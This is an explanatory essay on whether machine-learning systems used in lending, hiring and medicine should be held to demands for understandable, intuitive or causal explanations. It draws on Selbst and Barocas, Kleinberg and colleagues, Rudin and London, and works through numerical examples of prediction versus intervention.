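# Whether to demand intuitive explanations from machine-learning systems, and how that differs from demanding causal relationships

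## What a predictive model learns, and what people ask it to explain

A predictive model is a function that a computer learns from data. It maps inputs, such as a patient's medical history or a loan applicant's income and debts, to an estimate of an outcome, such as death within a year or default on the loan. Many predictive models are black boxes, meaning that people cannot follow how they work, either because the model is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. Hospitals, lenders and public agencies use such models in decisions about people. For most of a decade, people have disagreed about whether these institutions should do so when nobody can say why a given output is right.

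David Weinberger, a technology writer and former philosophy professor long affiliated with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued in a January 2018 *Wired* op-ed, *Don't Make AI Artificially Stupid in the Name of Transparency*, that simplifying machine-learning models to make them explainable throws away the complexity that makes them worth using. When people build models themselves, they limit the variables to a number that a human mind can hold. Machine learning can produce models that accurately predict, say, the probability of a medical condition but that "cannot be reduced enough for humans to understand or to explain them", as Weinberger put it in a longer version quoted by Quartz. He proposed that societies govern such systems by deciding what they should optimize. Legislators can decide whether a self-driving car should favour speed or safety without knowing how a neural network works,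 and manufacturers can then build to that decision. But in a 2019 interview, which the Berkman Klein Center excerpted under the heading *how technology affects our ideas*, Weinberger granted that people will sometimes want AI they can understand, and called transparency "a tool, not an end in itself".

Others demand that anyone who makes a consequential decision about a person be able to explain it. Three months before Weinberger's op-ed, the research group AI Now published *Let's begin by removing 'black box' algorithms from core public agencies*, which called for agencies in criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education to stop using black-box systems. European law has since moved some way towards requiring explanations. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court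 of Justice of the European Union held that the customer must be able to understand which personal data went into the score and how the scoring company used them, and that handing over the algorithm would not be enough. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions that rest on high-risk systems. The consumer organisation BEUC gives the practical reason in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026): people who do not know why a decision went against them cannot challenge it. The dispute is still open. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) describes one group of philosophers who think sufficient accuracy makes explanations unnecessary, and another who think the people affected are owed reasons however accurate the system is.

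### Fitting and scoring a model

Programmers of traditional software write the rules that determine every prediction, but in machine learning, as Beisbart (2022) explains in *Philosophy of science at sea*, they specify only how the algorithm should learn. The dominant method, supervised learning, starts from past cases for which the right answer, called the label, is given.

In *Prediction Policy Problems*, for example, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) asked whether one could predict which patients would die soon after a hip or knee replacement. The operation is painful and recovery takes months, so it does little good to those patients. They used the records of 98,090 people on Medicare, the American public insurance for the elderly, who had the operation in 2010. The inputs were 3,305 variables from insurance claims that predated the surgery, including age, illnesses, injuries and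 use of health care. The label was whether the patient died between one and twelve months after the operation.

Fitting the model means finding a weight for each input so that the predictions come close to what happened. For a numerical outcome, the algorithm commonly looks for the function f that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λR(f)

Here yᵢ is the actual outcome in case i, f(xᵢ) is the prediction from that case's inputs, and the squared differences add up to the total error. R(f) is a penalty that grows as the weights grow, and λ sets how heavily it counts. The penalty is needed because an algorithm with thousands of inputs can match its past cases by fitting coincidences that will not recur in new ones. Kleinberg and colleagues give an example in which ordinary regression estimates one weight as 1, give or take 0.001, and another as 4, give or take 10. The 4 is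 the best unbiased estimate available, but it is so noisy that a forecaster would do better to shrink it towards zero. The procedure gives up some accuracy in the individual weights to predict more accurately.

Validation then tests the predictions against outcomes the algorithm did not train on. Kleinberg and colleagues fitted their model to 65,395 patients and tested it on the other 32,695. About 4 percent of all the patients had died in the period in question. Among the 1 percent with the highest predicted risk, 43.5 percent had died according to the paper's table, and 56 percent according to its text. Either figure is more than ten times the average.

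Researchers often summarize the results of such a test with the AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the chance that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so halving every estimated risk would not change it. A model with an excellent AUC can therefore still be badly wrong about how large the risks are.

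The LessWrong post *machine learning could be fundamentally unexplainable* presents a thought experiment about two clusters of protein in microscope images of tissue. Cluster A indicates cancerous cells with an AUC of 0.99, and cluster B with an AUC of 0.989. B is dark and ugly and looks like cancer, while A looks like healthy tissue even to a skilled oncologist. The AUC does not reflect this difference in appearance, or whether the cancer produces the clusters, the clusters contribute to the cancer, or some third thing produces both. To support a good score, an input needs only to be associated with the outcome and to remain so in the cases where people will use the model. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly argue that a prediction problem requires low prediction error but does not require the model's weights to be causal.

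### Interpretable models and post hoc explanations

Some models need no separate explanation. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) follows an imaginary researcher, Laura, who wants to predict students' grades in mathematics. Laura's first model is linear and has a single input, so it has the form

predicted grade = a + b × input

and anyone can read off what it does: when the input rises by one, the predicted grade rises by b. This is an interpretable model, one simple enough in form that a person can follow how it reaches its output. There is no agreed test for the property. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) notes that people tend to find a model interpretable when they feel they could code it by hand, as they might with a linear model or a short decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions).

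Laura then fits a three-layer neural network to all the available inputs. The mean squared error on test data falls from 16.0 to 8.9, so the typical error drops from four grade points to about three. But the model is harder to interpret, since it is quite unclear what the network's parameters correspond to in the students or their schooling. The example does not show how much accuracy is lost by choosing an interpretable model, because the network had more inputs than the line as well as a more complex form, and some of the improvement may come from the extra information.

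Someone who keeps the black box can try to give a post hoc explanation, an account of the black box's output that a separate method produces afterwards. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) describes how a widely used method called LIME does this. A bank's black box refuses a loan to an applicant named Steve. LIME builds a simple linear model that also refuses Steve, and the bank reports that model's weights as the explanation, telling him he would have got the loan if his income had been a certain percentage higher. Unlike Laura's line, which makes the predictions itself, Steve's linear model played no part in the decision. If another applicant, Stacey, asks for an explanation, LIME may give her a model with different weights, because a straight line can stay close to a curve near one point but cannot follow it everywhere.

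Babic and colleagues therefore regard such accounts as rationalizations. They think people can trust a model that nobody can explain, as long as it is reliable and there is a good ethical justification for using it, so they do not conclude that banks and hospitals must give up black boxes.

### The umbrella and the rain dance

People often want to change an outcome as well as predict it, and an association may be useless for changing it. Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate the difference with two decisions about rain. Someone who sees clouds in the morning and is deciding whether to take an umbrella to work only needs to know how likely rain is. The clouds are good evidence of that, whether or not anyone understands the weather. Another person faces a drought and is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance, which is worth the money only if dancing causes rain.

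They also put the distinction into a formula. Let X₀ be the decision, Y the outcome (rain) and π the payoff, which depends on both. The effect of the decision on the payoff is

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y × ∂Y/∂X₀)

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the direct value of the decision with the weather held fixed. An umbrella is worth a lot in rain and nothing in sunshine, so estimating this term requires predicting the weather, Y. The term ∂Y/∂X₀ is how much the decision changes the weather, and estimating it requires causal knowledge. Umbrellas do not affect rain, so ∂Y/∂X₀ is zero and deciding whether to take one requires only a prediction. A rain dance has no direct benefit, which makes ∂π/∂X₀ zero, so its value depends entirely on whether it causes rain.

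Few real decisions are purely prediction problems. An operation can itself kill the patient, and Kleinberg and colleagues excluded deaths in the first month partly to keep that causal effect out of what they were predicting. Even a pure prediction problem assumes some causal knowledge. The person with the umbrella already knows that umbrellas keep people dry, and the researchers took it as established that joint replacement improves patients' lives, so the model only has to supply the forecast.

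Statisticians write P(Y | X) for the probability of Y given that we observe X, and P(Y | do(X)) for the probability of Y given that we intervene to bring about X. The two can differ when there is a confounder, a common cause of X and Y that can make them correlated even if neither causes the other.

Suppose a village keeps records for 200 days, half in the wet season and half in the dry. It rains on 60 of the wet-season days and 10 of the dry-season days. By custom, the villagers dance on 80 wet-season days and 20 dry-season days, and the dancing has no effect on the weather. It rains on 50 of the 100 days with a dance, 48 in the wet season and 2 in the dry, so P(rain | dance) is 50 percent. It rains on 20 of the 100 days without one, so P(rain | no dance) is 20 percent. The two probabilities differ because the season is a confounder, affecting both how often the villagers dance and how often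 it rains. If the village council ordered a dance every day, it would still rain on 70 of the 200 days, so P(rain | do(dance)) is 35 percent, the same as if the council banned dancing.

A model whose only input is whether people are dancing would still be somewhat useful to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but worthless to the person facing the drought. Its AUC on these records is about 0.66, counting ties as half.

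### Two meanings of "why?"

The complete explanation for why this model puts the chance of rain today at 50 percent is that people are dancing. But rain is fairly likely today because it is the wet season, which appears nowhere in the model. Why the model gave this output is a different question from why the world is such that the output is right.

*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) writes X ↦ Ŷ for how a model turns inputs into predictions and X ↦ Y for how the inputs relate to real outcomes. The distinction is easy to miss in ordinary speech. "Higher debt raises the predicted risk of default" describes a model, while "higher debt raises the risk of default" describes borrowers, and the paper finds that applied researchers commonly shift from one kind of claim to the other without saying so. Even a true statement about X ↦ Y may report only an association. For example,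 rain may be more common on days when villagers dance, even though the dancing doesn't cause it.

Common definitions of interpretability concern the model. The textbook chapter *Interpretability* offers two, one of which is the degree to which a person can "consistently predict the model's result". Anybody can do that for the dancing model after a minute's study without learning anything about the weather. The other definition is about understanding "the cause of a decision", but that cause is whatever led to the decision, which need not be a cause of the outcome the model predicts.

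Weinberger's later essay *A Plea for Inexplicability* (2023) is about the world. It points out that people who say they do not know how a model works are admitting that it does work, and suggests that it sometimes works because it reflects something true about the world that is too complex to explain. The Austrian customer's question was, at least at first, about the model. One suggestion from the Court of Justice was to tell the customer how far changes in their personal data would have led to a different result. That would show what it takes to get a better score, but not whether a person who made those changes would become more likely to pay the phone bill.

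## Understandable, intuitive and causal are three different demands

Suppose the Austrian scoring company had handed over its complete formula, and one line deducted ten points from anyone who buys socks in packs of seven. The customer could understand that rule without help but would still want to know why buying socks that way is relevant to paying a phone bill.

In a law review article, *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) name the two problems separately. A model is inscrutable when its rules are "so complex, numerous, and interdependent that they defy practical inspection and resist comprehension". It is nonintuitive when people can see the relationship it relies on but cannot sensibly explain why that relationship exists. The sock rule is nonintuitive but not inscrutable. They set aside two more familiar complaints, that companies keep their models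 secret and that only programmers can read the code, because neither is unique to machine learning.

### What makes a model hard to follow

The article lists four mathematical properties that affect how easily people can follow a model. A linear model's output changes by the same amount for every equal step in an input, as Laura's line did for the mathematics grades. In a monotonic model, the output moves in only one direction as an input rises. In a continuous model, a small change in an input never makes the output jump. Dimensionality is the number of inputs.

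Selbst and Barocas cite a real credit-scoring system, described by the legal scholar Winnie Taylor in 1980, that was awkward in all four respects. Applicants who had lived at their address for less than six months got 39 points. Those who had been there between six months and 1 year 5 months got 30, and those between a year and a half and 3 years 5 months got 27. The score did not return to 39 until seven and a half years. One extra day at the six-month mark lowered the score by nine points, and longer residence first lowered the score and then raised it. Length of residence was only one of the inputs.

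Even so, a clerk with the residence rule on a card could apply it in seconds. An irregular rule is manageable if it is short. Large numbers of inputs cause more trouble, especially when the effect of one input depends on the value of another. A model with 3,305 inputs, the number Kleinberg and colleagues used to predict deaths after joint replacement, has more than five million pairs of inputs that might interact.

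Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, called the underlying ability simulatability, which means that a person can take the inputs and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the prediction in a reasonable time. Lipton argues that, by this standard, a linear model with enough inputs or a deep enough decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A person may also be able to simulate a single prediction but not the whole model. For example, anybody can follow one applicant through a tree that asks 20 yes-or-no questions in a row, but the tree can have more than a million endpoints, too many to keep in mind. Selbst and Barocas also allow for partial simulation, where a person knows how some of the inputs affect the output.

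In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli draws a related distinction between fathomable and intelligible models. A person can take in a fathomable model all at once, and can at least inspect an intelligible one piece by piece. A linear model with thousands of inputs is intelligible but not fathomable, and Zerilli thinks a deep neural network is neither.

Researchers who use simulatability must turn it into something they can check. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) asked people multiple-choice survey questions about a formula's output and recorded how often they were right. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) takes a simpler approach and limits the depth of its standard decision trees.

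Someone can work out every output without learning why the rule holds, as with the dancing model. Selbst and Barocas accept that simulatability is a limited notion of understanding, but treat it as the minimum that any fuller notion would require.

### Rules that fit no story

Their main example of a nonintuitive rule comes from the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who predicted that marketers will one day know which style of shoe to advertise to people from the fruit they most often eat for breakfast. Ohm called this "the age of the impossible-to-understand reason". But in one sense the reason is easy to understand, since a child could apply the rule "show sandals to people who eat mangoes". The rule doesn't explain why mango eaters would want sandals.

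Selbst and Barocas chose the word "nonintuitive" to distinguish cases like mangoes and sandals, about which nobody has any expectation, from counterintuitive results, which are the opposite of what people expected. When a model rated asthma as lowering the risk of dying from pneumonia, the result was counterintuitive because doctors firmly expected the reverse.

Social scientists use a similar test called face validity. A measure has face validity if it seems credible because it fits what people already understand about the subject. A loneliness questionnaire that asks how often someone eats alone has face validity, but one that asks for their shoe size would lack it even if shoe size correlated with loneliness.

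The technical literature can blur the difference between understandable and intuitive. Lipton describes a kind of transparency called decomposability, which requires every input, parameter and calculation to have "an intuitive explanation". His example is a node in a decision tree that stands for all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. "Intuitive" here means only that people can say what the part stands for. An input such as breakfast fruit would meet that requirement, so a model could be decomposable and still rest entirely on relationships that make no sense to anyone.

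### The complaint about "mere correlation"

Critics often state their objection in terms of causes. They say that a lender or employer should not decide people's fate on the basis of mere correlation. Selbst and Barocas think this misdescribes what bothers them. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Critics object to decisions that rest on mere correlation.
2. What they really object to is correlations that fit no familiar causal story.
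3. Familiar causal stories may be false.
4. True causal relationships may be complicated and strange.
5. So forcing models to rely on causes would not ensure that people find them intuitive, and a model that people find intuitive need not rely on causes.

The second step fits how people treat ordinary predictors. High scores on the SAT, the American college admissions test, do not cause high grades in college. Both depend on things like academic ability and study habits, as Macmillan's *The question of causation*, a chapter from a statistics textbook, explains. People criticize the SAT on many grounds, but seldom because its scores don't cause college grades. It is enough for them to know roughly why the two go together.

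But some complaints about correlation are about causes. Lipton points out that borrowers can improve their debt ratio, one of the inputs to American credit scores, by asking for higher credit limits while spending exactly as before. This raises their scores without improving their ability to repay. The problem is that people can change the input without changing the outcome. It can't be a lack of intuitiveness, because debt ratio is about as intuitive an input as a credit score could have. Step 2 is therefore true of many complaints, though Selbst and Barocas write as if it were true of all.

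Selbst and Barocas have good evidence for step 3 from their own experience. Researchers used LIME, the method that explained Steve's loan refusal, on a neural network that distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. They found that the network relied mainly on snow in the background. Most people can immediately explain this by saying that wolves tend to live where it snows. While writing about the example, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal had been in the snow and had to look it up. If it had been the huskies, people could have explained the result just as easily by pointing to sled dogs.

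A simple model can suggest a false causal story too. Lipton notes that the weight a linear model gives to flu vaccination can be positive or negative depending on its other inputs. Old people and people with weak immune systems are at higher risk from flu. If they also get vaccinated more often, a model without data on age and immunity may associate vaccination with higher risk. That weight is easy to understand, and someone who already distrusts vaccines will find it intuitive.

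Selbst and Barocas support step 4 by appealing to how people behave. Mood, sleep, food, deliberate choice and much else can contribute to a single action. They add that careful experiments turn up causes as unexpected as anything machine learning finds in old records. This is hard to dispute, but steps 3 and 4 are only claims about what may happen, so at most they show that demanding causes doesn't guarantee intuitive models. The demand could still help. Requiring every input to be a cause of the outcome would presumably remove breakfast fruit and many other oddities, and the remaining rules might be strange less often, though Selbst and Barocas have no figures on this.

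### Knowing that something works and knowing how

Causal knowledge can mean knowing how an intervention would change an outcome (the causal effect) or knowing the steps through which the cause produces that effect (the mechanism).

pyAgrum's *Smoking, Cancer and causality*, a tutorial for a software library, has a toy example that shows what it means to know the effect. In it, 40 percent of people smoke. Cancer strikes 30 percent of the smokers and 10 percent of everyone else. If smoking causes the difference and there is no confounder, then making everybody smoke would give a cancer rate of 30 percent:

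P(cancer | do(smoking)) = P(cancer | smoking) = 30 percent

The tobacco industry answered the real evidence on smoking by proposing a hidden confounder. *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality* (2013) gives the example of a genetic predisposition towards both cancer and the desire to smoke. If that were the entire explanation, smoking would make no more difference to cancer than the village's dancing made to the rain:

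P(cancer | do(smoking)) = P(cancer) = 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 10 = 18 percent

The two accounts fit the data equally well and differ only on what would happen if people changed their behaviour. Neither describes how smoke would damage a lung.

*Causal identification with $Y_0$* (2025) adds part of the mechanism. In its simpler model, smoking leaves tar in the lungs, tar raises the risk of cancer, and smoking also raises the risk directly. With no confounders, the effect of smoking is then

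P(cancer | do(smoking)) = Σ P(cancer | smoking, tar) × P(tar | smoking)

where the sum runs over the two possibilities, tar and no tar. Suppose that 80 percent of smokers have tar in their lungs, and that the chance of cancer is 34 percent for smokers with tar and 14 percent for smokers without it. The formula gives 0.8 × 34 + 0.2 × 14, which is 30 percent again. The extra step has not changed the answer about smoking, but it allows an answer to a new question. If somebody invented a filter that kept all the tar out and altered nothing else, this model would put smokers' risk at 14 percent. An experiment that compared smoking with not smoking could have established the 30 percent without anyone having heard of tar, but it would have revealed nothing about filters.

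This exposes a weak point in Selbst and Barocas. They write that where causes are complicated, the only advantage of a causal model would be more reliable predictions, "because the models would be deterministic rather than probabilistic". They add that this should not satisfy critics who already refuse to accept accuracy as a justification. But both accounts of smoking are causal and neither is deterministic. Each gives a smoker a chance of cancer. The standard formal tool, the structural causal model, has room for chance built in. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, write its equations in the form

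Vᵢ ← fᵢ(the direct causes of Vᵢ, Uᵢ)

Here Vᵢ is a variable such as cancer, and Uᵢ stands for unobserved influences. Because these influences vary from person to person, the model's predictions are probabilities. Selbst and Barocas acknowledge in a footnote that random factors may account for part of an outcome such as loan default. Perhaps they had in mind the complete causal account that some critics seem to imagine.

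Causal models do not reliably predict better either, though many researchers expect them to, at least when conditions change. *From Signals to Causes* (2026) describes a hypothetical model that estimates lung cancer risk from scans and has learned scanner quirks that happened to correlate with cancer in its training data. It may fail when the hospital buys a new scanner, whereas a model built on smoking history and genetic predisposition would keep working. *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested this expectation on 16 prediction tasks, comparing models that used only likely causes of the outcome with models that used every available input. The models with every input were more accurate in both the original and new settings, and they lost no more accuracy between the two than the causal models did.

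One reason is that effects can be excellent evidence. Kostin and colleagues give the example of a model restricted to the causes of skin cancer, which cannot use its symptoms. Their results, which concern linear models, suggest that causal knowledge helps most when the new setting differs greatly from the old one.

So Selbst and Barocas credit causal models with a doubtful advantage and leave out the most important one, predicting what would happen if somebody intervened. The mistake does not affect their conclusion that causes can be strange, but it makes the demand for causes look less reasonable than it is. Anybody deciding whether to tell people to stop smoking needs to know which of the two accounts is true, even if the answer is unintuitive.

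### Which combinations are possible

Understandable, intuitive and causal can each be present or absent, which allows eight combinations. The table has examples of six.

| Rule or model | Understandable? | Intuitive? | Causal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking raises the risk of lung cancer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yellowed fingers are a sign of lung cancer | Yes | Yes | No |
| A drug saves lives in trials, and nobody knows how | Yes | No | Yes, though the mechanism is unknown |
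| Breakfast fruit predicts taste in shoes | Yes | No | Presumably not |
| A simulation of thousands of real causes that all interact | No | No | Yes |
| A deep network that relies on thousands of mere associations | No | No | No |

The two missing combinations are models that are intuitive without being understandable. Selbst and Barocas rule these out, arguing that there can be "nothing intuitive about a model that resists all interrogation". That seems right about the relationships inside a model, but people can find the inputs sensible without knowing what the model does with them. For example, hardly anyone would object to using age and illnesses to predict deaths after joint replacement, but someone reassured by those inputs would still not know how the model combined them.

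Yellowed fingers show why people easily confuse intuitive explanations with causal ones. *What is "Cause" Anyway?*, a lecture slide from Stanford, uses them to illustrate the difference between observing and intervening. Cigarettes stain fingers, so stained fingers are evidence of lung cancer, but dyeing someone's fingers yellow does not affect their lungs. The sign is still intuitive because people know that smoking causes both the stains and the disease. An intuitive rule therefore needs some causal story, but the input need not cause the outcome. Hospital visits are also associated with cancer, but as *How causation is rooted into thermodynamics* (2022) points out, nobody expects keeping people away from hospitals to reduce cancer.

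The drug is the reverse case. A trial that randomly assigns patients to the drug or a placebo can establish that the drug saves lives, because no confounder can systematically favour one group. Doctors can then prescribe it without knowing the mechanism, as they did with aspirin for decades. The "No" under "Intuitive?" is debatable, because people are used to pills that work in ways they cannot see, and many would find the drug unremarkable. They would find it much stranger if it were an old remedy for foot fungus that turned out to relieve depression, though the evidence might be just as good.

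Whether a rule is intuitive can also change as people learn more. Suppose someone discovered that mango eaters mostly live in hot places. The shoe rule would immediately make sense, although only our knowledge would have changed. Understandability depends on the audience too, since a statistician can follow models that a loan applicant cannot, but whether an intervention would work does not depend on the audience.

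### What people want intuition for

Selbst and Barocas find three reasons in the literature for wanting to open black boxes. Some people think explanations are a matter of dignity. Others want to help those affected get a better result next time. Selbst and Barocas are most concerned with the third reason, which is to judge whether the model's rules are justified, meaning both valid and fair. They argue that people judge both by intuition, usually without noticing, and accept or reject a rule based on whether it seems reasonable or absurd.

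Checking an explanation against intuition often works. If a network recognizes wolves by the snow around them, anyone who learns this knows that the network has a problem, because a wolf is still a wolf when it stands on grass. Validation could easily miss the problem if the test and training photographs come from the same collection, since snow will predict wolves in both. People can draw on other knowledge of animals and weather, none of which is in the photographs.

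The legal scholars James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich imagined an employer whose model ranks job applicants by their taste in music. In the employer's data, musical taste is correlated with job performance, but also with membership of a group protected by discrimination law. They proposed that if the employer cannot explain why musical taste should predict performance, a court should presume that it is a proxy for group membership. The legal scholar Pauline Kim discussed a real finding that employees who had installed a web browser that did not come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. Kim thought such a finding is meaningful only if people can find a story to explain it. The chief analytics officer of the company involved offered the story that installing a browser shows that someone is an informed consumer who makes active choices.

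Selbst and Barocas reply that musical taste and job performance might have a common cause that nobody has thought of, and that failing to think of it does not show that the model is really tracking a protected group. They also object to checking the inputs one by one. American employment law requires a hiring test to have a "manifest relationship" to job performance. A statistically valid model of job performance can meet that standard as a whole even if none of its inputs obviously does.

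Patterns that are strange but not plainly wrong are the hardest to judge by intuition. Suppose, they suggest, that the pneumonia model had found a link with skin cancer instead of asthma. A doctor would not know whether this was a flaw in the data or a discovery. Computer scientists who inspect models for errors tend to remove only the rules that look plainly wrong, so the skin cancer rule would stay. Kim, and Grimmelmann and Westreich, would instead reject a rule that nobody can explain if the model puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Both approaches decide by default whether to keep the rule, without any new evidence about it.

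Selbst and Barocas worry that distrusting strange rules by default would throw away much of the value of machine learning, whose strength is finding true patterns that people would never have imagined. The loss depends on how many strange patterns are true, which they don't estimate. If most of them were quirks of data collection, like the snow, suspicion would be a sensible default.

### Documentation as an alternative

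They propose asking the developers why the rules are what they are. Developers would record their goals and the constraints they worked under, how these shaped the model, and how the institution uses the model's outputs.

Much of this can't be learned by inspecting the model. A lender that wants to avoid defaults will train a model to predict default, while one that wants to maximize profit may train it to predict the profit from each applicant. Two lenders can also use the same model differently. One might automatically reject everybody whose chance of default is above 50 percent, while a local credit union might send everyone between 40 and 60 percent to a loan officer. A predatory lender could use the same predictions to find people in poor neighbourhoods who will put up with high interest rates.

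The records could be public, like the environmental impact statements that American federal agencies have had to prepare since the 1970s. Developers would then have to describe the options they rejected as well as the ones they chose. Or the records could stay private until a court or regulator called for them. European data protection law already has something like the private version, requiring an impact assessment when processing personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk.

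Selbst and Barocas illustrate the difference with an imaginary lawsuit. A lender's model uses social media data that predict default reliably, though nobody can say why, and the model rejects Black applicants disproportionately. The applicants sue, and their lawyer asks the lead engineer what social media has to do with creditworthiness. If the law required an intuitive link, the engineer could only answer that the data predict default, and the lender would lose. With documentation, the engineer might show that the team had tested the model with and without the social media data and found that including the data reduced the racial disparity. In that case, a ban on unintuitive inputs would have made the outcome less fair.

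The example strongly supports using documentation to check fairness, because no amount of thought about social media would have revealed what that comparison did. Documentation is less helpful on validity. It can show that the team tested the model carefully, but not why people's social media activity is correlated with default, so it gives little warning of when the pattern might stop holding. A company also writes its own records, possibly with a future lawsuit in mind, though in court the other side could at least question the people who made the choices.

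The engineer might instead testify that more intuitive inputs would have predicted equally well but cost too much to collect. Selbst and Barocas are less sure how a court should treat that testimony, and think it would have to decide case by case. They also accept that neither intuition nor documentation will explain some models. A lender using such a model could still learn something by testing it on new borrowers. If the lender wanted to know whether changing people's behaviour would make them more likely to repay, it could run an experiment.

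## The argument that accurate predictions need no explanation

A lender can test a model it cannot explain, and many engineers and doctors think a good test is enough. In December 2017, a symposium on interpretable machine learning at the NIPS conference ended with a debate on whether people need interpretability at all (Krakovna, 2018). Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, argued that they do not. By one viewer's account of the recording, his main point was that testing is what matters in the end, and one of the examples was aspirin, which people took for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Rich Caruana, a Microsoft researcher who builds interpretable models for medicine, replied that people can find some faults in a test only if they can interpret the results.

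At the same conference, LeCun also quarrelled with Ali Rahimi, another researcher, who had compared machine learning to alchemy because its practitioners rely on methods whose success they cannot explain. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun answered that in the history of technology, working devices have almost always come before the theory that explains them.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that people can't fully explain how they recognize things either. In an interview for the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, he wrote a 2 on a piece of paper and asked what made it a 2. When pressed, people name some features, but Hinton can then show them 2s that have none of those features. He thinks radiologists have the same difficulty explaining how they read a scan, so he sees no reason to hold a neural network to a higher standard.

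The philosopher Alex John London worked these ideas into a full argument about medicine in 2019, and Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, wrote a direct reply. The argument has four premises:

1. The most accurate models are often ones that people cannot understand.
2. Medicine already relies on treatments that nobody can explain, and is right to do so.
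3. Careful testing is enough to show that a model is reliable.
4. Preferring a less accurate model costs lives.

London concludes that a blanket requirement for medical models to be explainable is unfounded and may do harm. The conclusion covers only fields where people know little about the underlying causes. Structural engineers can calculate the load on each part of a bridge and explain their design choices, and London thinks it reasonable to expect that of them.

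### Whether the best models have to be black boxes

In 2016 the American defence research agency DARPA announced a programme on explainable AI and described an "inherent tension" between how accurately a model predicts and how well people can explain it. The announcement included a chart showing accuracy falling as explainability rose. Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke University, points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that the chart was not based on data and that its axes had no units. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict.

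Rudin's claim is mainly about structured data, meaning tables whose columns stand for things people recognize, such as age or number of previous arrests. Rudin says deep neural networks often predict no better than much simpler methods if analysts prepare such data properly.

One example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 inputs. Rudin reports that a machine-learning method called CORELS produced an equally accurate model with three rules. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

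The short model also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If staff get 1 percent of the entries on the COMPAS survey wrong, the chance that all 130 are right is 0.99¹³⁰, or 27 percent, so nearly three surveys in four contain an error. An accuracy figure from clean research data would not reflect these errors.

Rudin also worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The team had trouble tickets written in free text, records of manhole inspections and accounts of cables going back to the 1890s. When they ran different algorithms on the same version of the data, the results differed by at most 1 percent. They gained much more by interpreting the models, which revealed errors in the data and false assumptions about where it came from that they could correct before trying again. The most accurate models they found were simple ones with meaningful inputs.

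Not everyone who favours interpretable models agrees. Caruana, in *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models*, says that the most accurate models usually are not very intelligible and that people must often trade one for the other. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) likewise holds that it can be hard to make transparent models as accurate as black boxes. The two sides may disagree partly because they compare different things. If two algorithms are trained on the same table of data, the more complex one may well be slightly more accurate. Rudin considers the whole project, in which people who understand their model can go back and improve the data.

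That advantage is smaller for images. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so a rule about one pixel would explain nothing, however short it was. Rudin accepts that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there, though designers can build some forms of it into a network without losing accuracy. Text and weather data are more like images than tables of arrests, because one word or air-pressure reading means little without thousands of others. The strongest language models are enormous neural networks, and no short list of rules can match them.

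So the first premise is true for some kinds of data but doubtful for others. Rudin had never come across a high-stakes decision that required a black box, but had worked on health care, criminal justice, energy and finance, where much of the data comes in tables.

Could a hospital keep its complex network and attach a simple explanation to it? *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) shows that this is sometimes mathematically impossible. Let κ_f(δ) be the lowest complexity that an explanation of the model f can have if its error is to stay within δ. Suppose a regulator demands an explanation with an error below δ and a complexity below k. If

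k < κ_f(δ)

then nobody can comply, because every explanation that is simple enough is too inaccurate. This follows almost directly from the definition. The more worrying result is that for financial data with many inputs, the complexity of an accurate explanation would grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

This limit applies to imitating an existing model, whereas Rudin proposes replacing it. The theorem doesn't rule out a simpler model that disagrees with the black box about many individual borrowers but predicts default equally well overall.

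Rudin would keep black boxes out of high-stakes decisions unless someone demonstrates that no interpretable model can be as accurate. Nobody could strictly meet that standard, since failing to find such a model doesn't prove that none exists. But it seems fair to ask anyone who proposes a black box to make a serious attempt at an interpretable model first, and to report how both models performed.

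### The comparison with aspirin

Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilize mood for half a century, and when London wrote, it was still uncertain why it works. Hatherley and colleagues mention other examples people have used to make the same point, including penicillin, common antidepressants and electroconvulsive therapy for severe depression.

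London draws on Aristotle's observation that people with experience and no theory often get better results than people with theory alone. For example, someone who knows only that chicken is healthy can give useful advice, whereas someone who knows that lean meat is healthy cannot do so without knowing which meats are lean.

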